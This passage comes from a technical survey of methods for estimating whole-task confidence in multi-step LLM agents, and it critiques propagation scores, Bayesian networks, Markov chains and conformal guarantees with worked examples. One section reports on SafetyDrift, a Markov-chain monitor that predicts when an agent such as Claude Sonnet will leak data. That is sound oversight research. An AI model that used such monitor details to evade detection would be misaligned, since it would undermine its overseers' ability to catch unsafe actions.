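| 50% (independent) | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | Undefined |

The score falls as the second step follows the first guess more closely, and for an exact copy the normaliser divides by zero. A run in which the agent guesses once and then proceeds confidently would look almost certain. The ablation that removes the intrinsic terms must have used a different normaliser, because the printed one has no denominator without them. UProp's measured gains in AUROC stand, but they are not evidence that it estimates inherited uncertainty accurately.

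In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe UProp differently, as a measure of how much the agent's actions reveal about factors unknown to the model. For an agent that knowingly flips a fair coin, that measure is 0, but UProp's own definition gives 1 bit at the second step.

### Entropy and the chance of failure

UProp assumes that the agent's decisions completely determine what it observes. This is reasonable for a Linux terminal or a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but not for a conversation with a passenger. Suppose an airline's agent always asks which of two flights the passenger wants, the passenger chooses each with probability 1/2, and the agent books the chosen flight. Before the run, the booking has an entropy of 1 bit. Its intrinsic uncertainty is 0 because the agent does as the passenger asked. Its extrinsic uncertainty is also 0 because the agent's only earlier decision, to ask the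 question, is always the same. The two parts therefore add up to 0 bits instead of 1.

The missing bit of entropy comes from the passenger's choice of flight. Lin and colleagues give the chain rule that includes it, which has a term for each observation as well as each action. Oh and colleagues list the uncertainty of users and tools among the field's unsolved problems. Even with the observation terms, the result would be the entropy of the run, not its chance of failing. The passenger's choice, for example, adds 1 bit without making failure more likely.

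Variety in the agent's own actions has the same problem. In the table, the agent chooses between options A and B at the first step.

| What the agent does | Entropy of the run | UProp's total before normalising | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin, then follows the result; A and B both work | 1 bit | 2 bits | 100% |
| Flips a coin, then follows the result; only A works | 1 bit | 2 bits | 50% |
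| Flips a separate coin at each step; only A works at either step | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Always chooses B; only A works | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent in the last row is certain to fail, yet both measures give it the lowest possible uncertainty. Entropy predicts failure only to the extent that an agent's wrong actions vary and its right ones don't. This is often true when a model is guessing at a fact, but not when an agent acts on the same misunderstanding every time.

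Semantic entropy groups candidates by meaning, which removes some harmless variation, such as different wordings of one request. On AgentBench-OS, however, it averaged 0.738, slightly below plain predictive entropy at 0.748. Grouping by meaning also cannot show that two different actions would work equally well. UProp compares only the text of the actions, so two terminal commands that use different methods to count the same lines in a file look like disagreement.

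### Links between related steps

RUPA, the method by Ma and colleagues that links each step to earlier events in the record, also adds inherited uncertainty but needs only one run. It looks back over at most five steps for seven kinds of relation. These link the current step to the previous event, the latest message, repeated actions, signs of trouble, a step it continues, an alternative to it, and the original task.

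RUPA detects repetition by comparing the meaning of two steps, and it detects several other relations by keywords. Words such as "therefore" and "verify" mark a continuation, "instead" and "fallback" mark an alternative, and "error" or "timeout" in an observation marks trouble. Keyword matching takes little compute and needs no labels, but it can mislead. For example, when an agent successfully searches a log file for errors, the observation contains the word "error", which RUPA treats as a sign of trouble.

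RUPA also uses unlabelled runs to set the coefficient that scales each kind of link. Kinds whose strength varies more across those runs, relative to its average, get a larger coefficient. This avoids using task results, but the strength of a link can vary a lot without predicting failure.

RUPA adds two averages to a step's own uncertainty, one over linked events and one over the whole past. Both use earlier scores, which already include inherited uncertainty, so the score accumulates. Suppose every step has an uncertainty of 0.1, links only to the previous event, and matches the task perfectly. With the default settings, the score is 0.1 at the first step, 0.74 at the tenth and about 1.3 at the twentieth. The score therefore depends on the number of steps, as the product of step confidences does.

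This dependence on length makes the missing step-count baseline a serious gap in the evidence. Ma and colleagues also don't name the rule that combines the step scores into one number for the run, saying only that RUPA "aggregates" them. Earlier comparisons of the mean, minimum and last step showed that this choice can decide whether a score works.

Ma and colleagues also tested UProp on their six models. The table gives average AUROCs.

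| Task set | Entropy | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench* | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Terminal tasks | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GAIA | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

UProp came close to RUPA on customer service and beat it for two of the six models. For GPT-oss-120B the gap was large, 0.716 against 0.577. On terminal tasks, UProp did no better than entropy. The comparison probably underestimates UProp's performance, because Ma and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper. They also ran the sampling methods with three samples per query, whereas UProp's default is ten paths with ten candidates per step.

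The most relevant test by Ma and colleagues concerns runs in which the agent seemed sure of itself. They grouped MiniMax-M2.7's runs on GAIA by entropy. In the lowest-entropy group, token-based scores were at chance, about 0.5, while RUPA reached about 0.85. This suggests that the record of a run contains warning signs that are absent from the model's token probabilities. However, this is one group of runs from one model, and repeated actions or a long run could explain the difference without any inherited uncertainty.

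The motivating analysis is weaker. In failed runs, the step that looked riskiest had an average score of 0.981 on a measure of how closely it repeated earlier steps. Ma and colleagues don't report this average for successful runs, so the result doesn't show that repetition is a sign of failure.

With MiniMax-M2.7, removing half of RUPA's links lowered the average AUROC only from 0.718 to 0.705, while removing the propagation of uncertainty lowered it to 0.689. RUPA's scores can exceed 1 and are meant for ranking. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the scores could serve as probabilities.

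### Doubt lost between steps

UProp and RUPA reconstruct inherited uncertainty after the fact. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that each part of a system should pass on its uncertainty along with its output. When one part sends a search query, a tool call or an answer to the next, it sends only the text. A fragile decision then looks as sound as a firm one, so the next part relies on it too much. They call this effect confidence laundering.

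In one example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but the agent sends the same query in both. Any later estimate based on the query alone must therefore be the same in both cases, despite the difference in uncertainty.

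The argument is strongest when the next part of the system is a search engine, a different model or an agent that receives only a summary. If one model carries out the whole task, its record still contains the text that preceded the query, so the software could recover the uncertainty by running the model on that text again and recalculating the probabilities.

The aggregation rule determines how much this loss harms whole-task confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 flight changes, the product needs the agent's confidence in the fee given a correct reading of the fare rules, which is 0.94. An agent that has lost its doubt about the rules would report 0.94, while one that keeps its doubt would report 0.90, and the product would then count the doubt twice. The last-step rule needs the agent to keep its doubt, because 0.94 is too high for the two steps together and 0.90 is nearly right.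 So an engineer who starts passing doubt from step to step may also have to change the rule that combines the step confidences. Shi and colleagues do not propose such a rule.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to send a "carrier" of uncertainty along with each result. The carrier could be a number, a written note or part of the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while writing. They compared these options using Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on HotpotQA questions that it answered by searching the web. The model answered each question 20 times, and they grouped the answers by meaning, counting a question as uncertain if its answers were spread over many groups. A separate predictor then tried to identify the uncertain questions.

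| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The ranking of the four options is clear, but the accuracy figures make the weaker ones look better than they are. In a related analysis of 600 questions from the same set-up, 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the predictor used the same cut-off, always answering "uncertain" would have been right about as often as the predictor with the written description, and more often than the two weaker versions.

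The experiment also measures something narrower than the argument needs, because the predictor's target was whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were right. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. It is also unsurprising that a model's hidden states help predict its own behaviour. Shi and colleagues report separately that, for several models, adding an uncertainty signal made the next part of a system less overconfident, but they don't show that agents completed more tasks.

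Hidden states are available only to teams that run the model themselves, and the component that receives them must be able to read them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect simpler ways of passing on uncertainty to remain useful when a risk is easy to put into words. A team with only API access can still pass on a score or a written note.

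## Modelling dependence between steps explicitly

A rule that passes uncertainty from step to step can count the same uncertainty twice. An engineer can avoid this by modelling how one step's correctness affects the next. Some researchers use a network of conditional probabilities, and others use a chain in which the agent moves between a few states. Conformal prediction sets thresholds that hold for a whole run at a guaranteed rate, without estimating the dependence.

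### A network of correct and incorrect steps

A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow from each node to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. This is the chain rule of probability without the conditions that make no difference.

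In the network for the earlier 1,000 flight changes, an arrow runs from "the agent read the fare rules correctly" to "the fee is right". The agent reads the rules correctly with probability 0.95. The fee is right with probability 0.94 after a correct reading and 0.14 after a wrong one. Nobody can see these two nodes during a run, so the network also needs a node for something observable. Suppose an automatic check on the fee raises an alarm for 80% of wrong fees and 10% of right ones.

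| | Before the check | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read the rules correctly | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Fee is right | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The check covers only the fee, but if it raises an alarm, the chance that the agent misread the rules goes from 5% to 21%, so rereading them may be worthwhile. If there is no alarm, the chance that both steps were right rises from 89% to 97%, whereas a running product of step probabilities can never rise.

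*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for agents that look up documents to answer questions. It has one node each for the planner, which decides what to search for, the evaluator, which judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and the generator, which writes the answer. A fourth node represents the overall result. For the planner and evaluator, the observed signal is how much ten resampled outputs differ in meaning from the one the agent used. For the generator, it is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. If the evaluator sends the agent back to search again, the network uses only the last round.

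The overall node is OK only if all three stages are OK. Donaldson and colleagues give no table that makes one stage depend on another, and they enter each stage's confidence as its own starting probability, so the network's result is the product of the three confidences. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.504. If the run fails, the chance that a given stage failed is that stage's failure probability divided by 0.496, or 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The stage with the lowest confidence is always the most likely to have failed. In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe the network as modelling how errors pass to later stages, but it can do so only if someone fills in tables that link the stages.

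The experiments used 200 questions from each of two sets and two OpenAI models. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Questions and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

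The network did slightly better than the generator's signal alone on HotpotQA and slightly worse on StrategyQA, but the differences are too small to trust with 200 questions. Its calibration error was 0.14 and 0.11 on HotpotQA but 0.48 and 0.49 on StrategyQA, where it greatly overestimated the chance of failure. The models get far fewer questions right on HotpotQA than on StrategyQA, so a rule that always gives low confidence would look well calibrated on HotpotQA. The experiments score the network against the final answer, so they don't test whether it attributes failures to the right stage.

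*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) tested a similar network on agents that prepare insurance data, fit a model of claims, review it and explain it. This network was also too pessimistic. The agents ran ten times on each of three small open models. Average confidence in the individual agents was between 0.81 and 0.92, and the network combined these into 0.73, 0.55 and 0.60 for the three systems. The systems completed 80%, 90% and 80% of their runs successfully, so the one that succeeded most often had the lowest combined confidence. Custers and Aslansefat also planted errors in the data. The system built on Llama 2 detected only 45% of them, and its combined confidence stayed at 0.73.

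### Letting later steps block an error

A network can model dependence without a full table for every node. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, studied systems in which several agents pass messages to one another. They treat an agent's output as wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or accepts a wrong message. If u is the chance of its own mistake, r₁ to rₖ are the chances that the messages it received are wrong, and α₁ to αₖ are the chances that it accepts each wrong message, its output is wrong with probability

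r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − α₁r₁)…(1 − αₖrₖ)

This form is called a noisy-OR. For the fee, u is 0.06 and the chance that the agent misread the rules is 0.05. Setting α to 0.85 reproduces the earlier table, and the formula then gives 0.10, the fee's marginal failure rate.

In a long chain, the chance that the last output is wrong depends heavily on α. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 5% chance of its own mistake. If every later step accepts every earlier error, α is 1 and the formula becomes the product rule, which gives a 92% chance that the last output is wrong. If each step accepts half of the errors that reach it, that chance levels off at just under 10%, however long the chain. At the same rate, the earlier formula for repairs gave only a 28% chance of success, because it allowed the agent one opportunity to fix each mistake. Here, every later step is another opportunity. This assumption may suit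 a chain of drafts, but later steps may be unable to undo a forbidden flight change.

The formula assumes that errors from different agents are independent of each other and of the receiving agent's own mistakes. This assumption fails if two agents copied the same wrong figure. The formula also needs the chance that an agent accepts a message when the message is wrong. Nobody can observe this during a run, so Liu and colleagues substitute the agent's own report of how far it accepted the message. Their method needs no training and raised AUROC by an average of 6.1% relative to the step scores it started from. AUROC rose most on medical questions, from 0.600 to 0.791, and fell most on school mathematics, from 0.535 to 0.498.

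With u and α fixed, more doubt about an earlier message can only raise the estimated risk. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this restriction. Their model learns two effects for every exchange, one for when the sender was right and one for when it was wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk. It can therefore represent an agent that corrects a mistake or one that abandons a correct answer it was given. Its AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a model using only the last agent's output. In systems where agents work one after another, using the risk accumulated over the whole chain instead of only the previous agent's own doubt added 0.024 to AUROC.

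Ganguly and colleagues trained their method on a correctness label for every agent, which they could produce by comparing each agent's answer with the answer key. An airline's agent has no answer key for an individual step, such as its fifth tool call. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that local correctness is ill-defined on long tasks, because several actions may be right at each step. Ganguly and colleagues' method also needs the receiving agent's reply before it can score an exchange, so it cannot warn an agent before that agent acts.

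### A chain that ends in success or failure

A network with a node for every step grows as the run gets longer. A Markov chain instead places the agent in one of a few states after each step and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. In an absorbing chain, some states are final. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) fits such chains to agent runs, with success and failure as the final states. Reliability engineers have done the same for ordinary software since at least 1980.

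Suppose an agent is either on track or astray, with these probabilities for its next step:

| Now | On track next | Astray next | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Astray | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

Let r₁ be the chance of eventual success from on track and r₂ the chance from astray. Each equals the average of the chances in the states the agent may enter next:

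r₁ = 0.85r₁ + 0.05r₂ + 0.10

r₂ = 0.30r₁ + 0.60r₂

The second line gives r₂ = 0.75r₁. Substituting this into the first gives r₁ = 0.10 / 0.1125, or 0.89, and r₂ is then 0.67. For any number of states, the same equations are r = Qr + b, where Q holds the probabilities of moving between the states that are not final and b holds the chances of immediate success. Their solution is

r = (I − Q)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ are the average numbers of steps the agent will spend in each state. Starting on track, it spends 8.9 steps on track and 1.1 astray. Each step on track has a 0.10 chance of success, which again gives 0.89.

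If straying were final, an agent that is on track would have a 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, chance of success. (This matches the chance of success from astray only by coincidence.) The chain rule also gives 0.67 if any error counts as fatal, because that is the chance that the agent finishes without ever straying. Recoveries therefore add 22 percentage points.

The chain also lets developers compare possible improvements before building them. Halving the chance of straying, from 0.05 to 0.025, and raising the chance of staying on track by the same amount increases the probability of success from 0.89 to 0.94. Raising the chance of recovery at each step from 0.30 to 0.40, and lowering the chance of staying astray by the same amount, increases it from 0.89 to 0.91.

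All these figures assume unlimited steps. For a limit of d steps, Tran-Truong and Le give the chance of success as the starting state's entry in (I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹b. In the example, that chance is 0.59 with a limit of ten steps, 0.78 with twenty and 0.88 with fifty. An agent that is on track with five steps left has a 0.38 chance of success. In the household runs, agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of cases and rarely finished, so a chain that ignores the limit would badly overstate their chances.

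### Does the present state say enough?

The calculation is exact only if the next state depends on the current state alone. An agent that has strayed three times may be more likely to stray again than one that never has, even if both are now on track. Variation in task difficulty also breaks this assumption, because a run's earlier steps are evidence of how hard its task is.

Tran-Truong and Le test the assumption in two ways before they use a chain. They compare the times at which successful runs finish with the times the chain predicts, and they check whether a chain whose next state depends on the last two states fits well enough to justify its extra parameters. On 15 sets of simulated runs with a two-step memory, the first test never rejected the assumption, while the second rejected it for all 15. Matching the distribution of finishing times is therefore weak evidence that the chain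 is right.

Tran-Truong and Le tested the whole method on seven simulated agent frameworks. For each, they fitted a chain to 200 runs and compared its predictions with 200 further runs. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was always within 0.053 of the observed share. But they generated these runs from absorbing chains, so the test shows only that the method can recover a chain where one exists.

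Real runs fit these chains less well. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) used chains to predict when an agent will leak data or do something similarly unsafe. They collected 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks and gave each step one of five risk levels. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one (p < 0.001). A chain with a one-step memory predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, against 81.6% with two steps and 83.6% with three. They kept the one-step chain because a monitor with a two-step memory caught the same 94.7% of violations with the same 11.8% false-alarm rate. A chain that fails the test can still be good enough for an alarm, but it would need to fit better to give accurate probabilities of success.

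Pooling different kinds of task also distorted their results. Agents at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at "critical", even though higher levels carried higher risk within each kind of task. This happened because the mild steps came disproportionately from communication and research tasks, all of which ended in violations. Fitting a separate chain to each kind of task fixes this if the engineer knows the kinds in advance.

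Multiplying rates along a chain can also repeat the product rule's mistake. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in financial reports that four agents passed along, with an automatic check at each of the three handovers. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6% survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that agents had rounded or reformatted. Their counts also suggest dependence, since the first check alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught only 76.9%. About 94% of the figures that escaped the first check therefore escaped the other two as well, compared with the 43% expected from multiplying the rates.

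### How states get their labels

An agent's log doesn't record whether the agent is "on track" or "astray", though those states make the arithmetic easier. Tran-Truong and Le describe each step by visible features, such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry. They use a clustering algorithm to group similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". They then count the moves between states, adding one to every count so that an unseen move doesn't get a probability of zero.

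Such states describe what the agent is doing and may give little information about whether it is doing it well. In one illustrative chain, the chance of immediate success ranged only from 0.034 to 0.082 across six states, with overlapping intervals. Tool calls with the right date and the wrong date would normally fall into the same state. SAUP's hidden Markov model is meant to have more meaningful states, but people have to label them.

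Dhodapkar and Pishori include some history in the state. Their risk levels depend on the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool the agent has used so far, neither of which can decrease. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model labelled the rest. The chain's only final state is a violation, with no state for finishing safely, so it implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, although only 3% of the debugging runs and 4% of the system-administration runs did. This makes the long-run probability of a violation meaningless, so they rely on predictions a few steps ahead.

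### Guarantees for a whole run

Conformal prediction replaces an estimate of success with a set of candidate answers, such as "basic economy or standard economy" for a ticket, that contains the right one at a chosen rate. An engineer takes past cases with known answers and gives each a score that is high when the model rated the right answer unlikely. For a 95% guarantee from 99 cases, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. In a new case, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. The right answer's score in the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the cases, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

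This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. It doesn't require a good model, since a bad one just produces larger sets.

Guarantees for single steps combine poorly. Without knowledge of how the steps depend on one another, the only general tool is the union bound, which caps the chance that at least one step fails at the sum of the steps' failure chances. Lin and colleagues note that if each of T steps has a risk of α, the guaranteed risk for the run grows to T × α. For twenty steps at 95%, the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the joint guarantee is 0%. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run this way requires 99.75% at each step, which takes at least 399 past cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every answer.

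Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, avoids the sum by calibrating whole runs. For each past run, the engineer finds the highest score at any stage and sets one threshold on these maxima. Every stage stays within the threshold exactly when the highest score does, so

P(all stages within the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, since each run supplies only one number. In principle, 19 runs are enough for a 95% guarantee over twenty steps.

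Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to encyclopedia entries and classifies them. The three stages are fixed and use specialised models, so the pipeline differs considerably from an agent. Kotte set each threshold using 1,000 sentences, and the table shows how often all three stages stayed within their thresholds on 500 others.

| Target | A threshold per stage, no correction | Union bound | One joint threshold |
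|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

The joint threshold missed the 80% target, which should happen only by chance or when exchangeability fails. A check on the name-finding stage suggests that exchangeability did fail. At a 95% target, that stage reached 90.6%, but it averaged 95.0% when Kotte shuffled the calibration and test sentences together and split them again at random. The original calibration and test sentences apparently differed enough to break the guarantee, even though both came from one collection of news text.

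The percentages also don't measure correctness. Kotte's formulas compute each score from the label the pipeline *predicted*, so a sentence counts as "covered" when the models' confidence in their output was high enough, whether or not that output was correct. Kotte acknowledges that the method does not make an incorrect pipeline correct. A guarantee about correctness requires scoring the true answer at every stage of the calibration runs.

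Even then, the guarantee is an average over all runs, not a confidence in any single run. Suppose half of an agent's runs produce a single answer at every step, and 80% of those runs get every answer right. The other half produce larger sets that always contain the right answers. Coverage is 90%, but if an operator accepts only the runs with single answers, 20% of the accepted runs will contain an error. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises this problem for systems that pass a question from one model to another until one gives a single answer. It proposes checking the rate of accepted errors stage by stage.

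Exchangeability is hard for agents to satisfy. A new model, a changed prompt or a holiday surge in unusual requests can break it. Using the guarantee can also break it. If an agent stops or asks for help whenever a prediction set grows too large, later runs will differ from the ones the engineer calibrated on. Steps within a run are not exchangeable with one another either, so 50 runs of 20 steps count as 50 cases, not 1,000.

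### The labelled runs each approach needs

To learn a Bayesian network, an engineer needs the result of each run and a label for each step. The table rows that describe what happens after an error are the hardest to fill. In the 1,000 flight changes, the agent misread the rules only 50 times and still got the fee right in seven of those runs. That gives a 0.14 chance of a right fee after a misreading, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.26. The tables also grow quickly. A step that depends on ten earlier ones needs 1,024 rows, unless the engineer assumes a simpler form such as the noisy-OR.

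A Markov chain built from visible features needs only each run's final result, not step labels. With six non-final states and two final ones, it has 42 probabilities to estimate, or 252 with a two-step memory. It uses data efficiently because it treats a move from "plan" to "tool call" the same at step 5 as at step 45, but an agent may behave differently once its record is long.

Conformal prediction requires complete runs with the right answer known at every step. After a wrong action, the right answer at the next step may change or no longer exist, so runs without errors are the most useful for calibration.

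Long runs without errors are scarce. If each step succeeds 95% of the time independently, only 77 of 1,000 runs reach step 50 without an error. A hazard of 5% measured on 77 runs has a margin of error of about five percentage points, as large as the hazard. The surviving runs are also mostly on easy tasks, as in the earlier mixture, so a hazard measured on them is almost useless for estimating the hazard on hard ones.

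An engineer can create more clean histories by replaying an expert's correct steps and letting the agent take over at step 50. But the agent didn't take those earlier steps itself, so it may not behave as it would after 49 correct steps of its own.

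## Estimating whole-task confidence directly

A monitor can estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds directly, which avoids modelling the dependence between steps. The estimate can come from the agent's own forecast, from a small statistical model applied to the record of the run, or from repeating the task and checking whether the results agree.

### Forecasts during a run

A running forecast is the agent's estimate, after each step, of how likely the task is to succeed. It covers both the steps already taken and those still to come, and it can rise or fall.

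In the earlier version of the flight change, the first three steps are all correct with probability 0.83. The passenger always agrees to a correct proposal and agrees to half of the wrong ones. Suppose the booking works 95% of the time and the agent can't repair a mistake. Before the passenger replies, the chance of success is 0.83 × 0.95, or 0.79. A yes raises it to 0.91 × 0.95, or 0.86. A no, which comes 8.5% of the time, lowers it to 0. Weighted by how often each reply comes, the two new forecasts still average 0.79. New evidence can raise or lower a calibrated forecast, but the expected change is zero.

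Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated forecasts drift from this ideal, growing more overconfident as runs get longer, for Qwen and Llama models and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast started 0.117 below the success rate and ended 0.420 above it. They therefore check calibration at set points along a run, using a measure they call the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error.

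Some of this drift can arise without any change in the agent's forecasts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs succeed within a 50-step limit, and the agent always forecasts 0.5. That forecast is calibrated at the first step. By step 30, 400 of the successful runs have finished, and only 100 of the 600 runs still going will succeed, so the forecast is now 0.33 too high. To stay calibrated, an agent has to lower its forecast because it is still working. A baseline that counts steps learns to do this from past runs.

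On ALFWorld, the stated forecasts ranked worse than that baseline, and Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 was below chance. The baseline's AUROC for Llama was 0.768. A forecast that only rose with each step would reverse the baseline's ranking and score about 0.23. Llama's AUROC is close to that, so growing confidence late in failing runs could explain much of its poor ranking.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

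Isotonic regression can correct the average of a set of forecasts but not their order. If higher forecasts go with lower success rates, the best curve it can fit is flat.

Suppose an agent gives 100 forecasts of 0.6, of which 20 come true, and 100 forecasts of 0.9, of which 5 come true. The AUROC is 0.33. Isotonic regression can't assign 0.20 to the lower forecast and 0.05 to the higher one, so it merges the groups and assigns 0.125 to both. The merged forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.5. Llama's forecasts were merged in the same way and all ended up near 0.11.

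That figure is far below the 31.7% of runs in which Llama succeeded because a failed run contributes more steps to the data than a successful one. If failed runs used all 50 steps, successful ones must have averaged about 13.

A curve that was allowed to decrease would raise the AUROC in the example from 0.33 to 0.67. But it would treat high confidence as a sign of failure, which could do serious harm on tasks where high confidence goes with success. Fitting a separate curve at each step number is safer. It would correct the drift and probably raise the AUROC over all steps. However, much of that gain would come from the step number, and the curves still could not reverse the order of two runs at the same step.

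### Keeping earlier doubts in the record

Zhang and colleagues try to improve the agent's own confidence by letting it read its earlier doubts. After every action, their prompt requires a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an explanation that covers the agent's concerns, information that might be missing and the alternatives it considered. The software stores both in the history that the model reads before its next action. No rule blocks an action when confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues expect the written doubts to make the model less likely to commit itself and more likely to look for information.

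One household task is to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. In an example of a stored entry, the agent gives a confidence of 0.65 and notes that it can see a bowl but not the lamp, which might be in a closed container or elsewhere. Without that note, the record would show only that the agent had examined the desk.

The table compares an agent that has this memory with a plain agent, which states its confidence but does not store it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Both error columns use the last confidence of each run. The final column gives the Brier score of a forecast that always equals the agent's success rate.

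| Tasks and agent | Solved | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.232 |
| ALFWorld, with memory | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
| WebShop, plain | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.288 | 0.207 |
| WebShop, with memory | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.245 | 0.215 |

The memory roughly halved the calibration error on WebShop and cut it by almost two-thirds on ALFWorld, but the agent solved only three more of the 140 tasks in each set. The AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.96 on ALFWorld but stayed at about 0.86 on WebShop, so the better calibration on WebShop probably came from lower confidence scores, not from the agent getting better at telling successes from failures.

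On ALFWorld, the memory agent's confidences separate successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly, but their Brier score is barely better than that of a constant confidence. This suggests that the confidences lie in a narrow range. An agent stating 0.70 on every success and 0.68 on every failure would have a perfect AUROC and a Brier score of 0.22. Fitting a curve that maps confidence to success rate would help a great deal here, because the order is already right.

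The prompt may contribute to the problem because, like Matsnev's, it does not specify whether the number refers to the action or the task. In the published record of one failed run, the plain agent moved the same bowl on and off a desk until it reached the 50-step limit. Its stated confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.95, ending at 0.85. Those numbers make sense as confidence in the next action, but not in the whole task. Asking explicitly about the task would remove the ambiguity, although Lin and colleagues' results show that this alone does not produce good forecasts.

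Zhang and colleagues also built a version that reconsiders any action whose confidence falls below a threshold. It proposes up to three alternatives and picks the one with the most agreement and confidence. It solved 74.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 42.9% of WebShop tasks. But reconsidering often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent's own reasoning led it to settle on a wrong plan. The last-step calibration error on ALFWorld was 0.174, compared with 0.109 for the memory alone. An engineer who lets an agent reconsider low-confidence actions therefore has to recalibrate its confidence afterwards.

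The memory needs no training or token probabilities, so it works with models available only through an API. Zhang and colleagues warn that small models, such as those with fewer than 7 billion parameters, are worse at expressing uncertainty in words.

### A small model trained on whole runs

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents a statistical method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which reduces the token probabilities of a finished run to 48 numerical features.

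| Group of features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 19 | How token probabilities rise and fall within steps and from one step to the next |
| Position | 14 | The level and spread of token probabilities in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How uneven the token probabilities are within steps, and how much this varies over the run |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and the number of tokens in them |

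A logistic regression turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a whole-task confidence:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

Training fits the constant b and the weights w to past runs with known results, with a penalty for large weights. One version of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The resulting model kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the task set, and had lower calibration error than the full model on all eight sets. Zhang, Xiong and Wu prove that more information never makes the best possible prediction worse, but a model fitted to a few hundred runs can still do worse with more features.

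They tested HTC on up to 500 runs from each of eight sets of questions, which agents answered by writing code that could call tools such as web search. Three of the sets ask for facts: SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. Four test difficult reasoning: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (questions hard even for experts). The eighth is GAIA. A language model judged whether each answer was right, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of the answers the experts checked.

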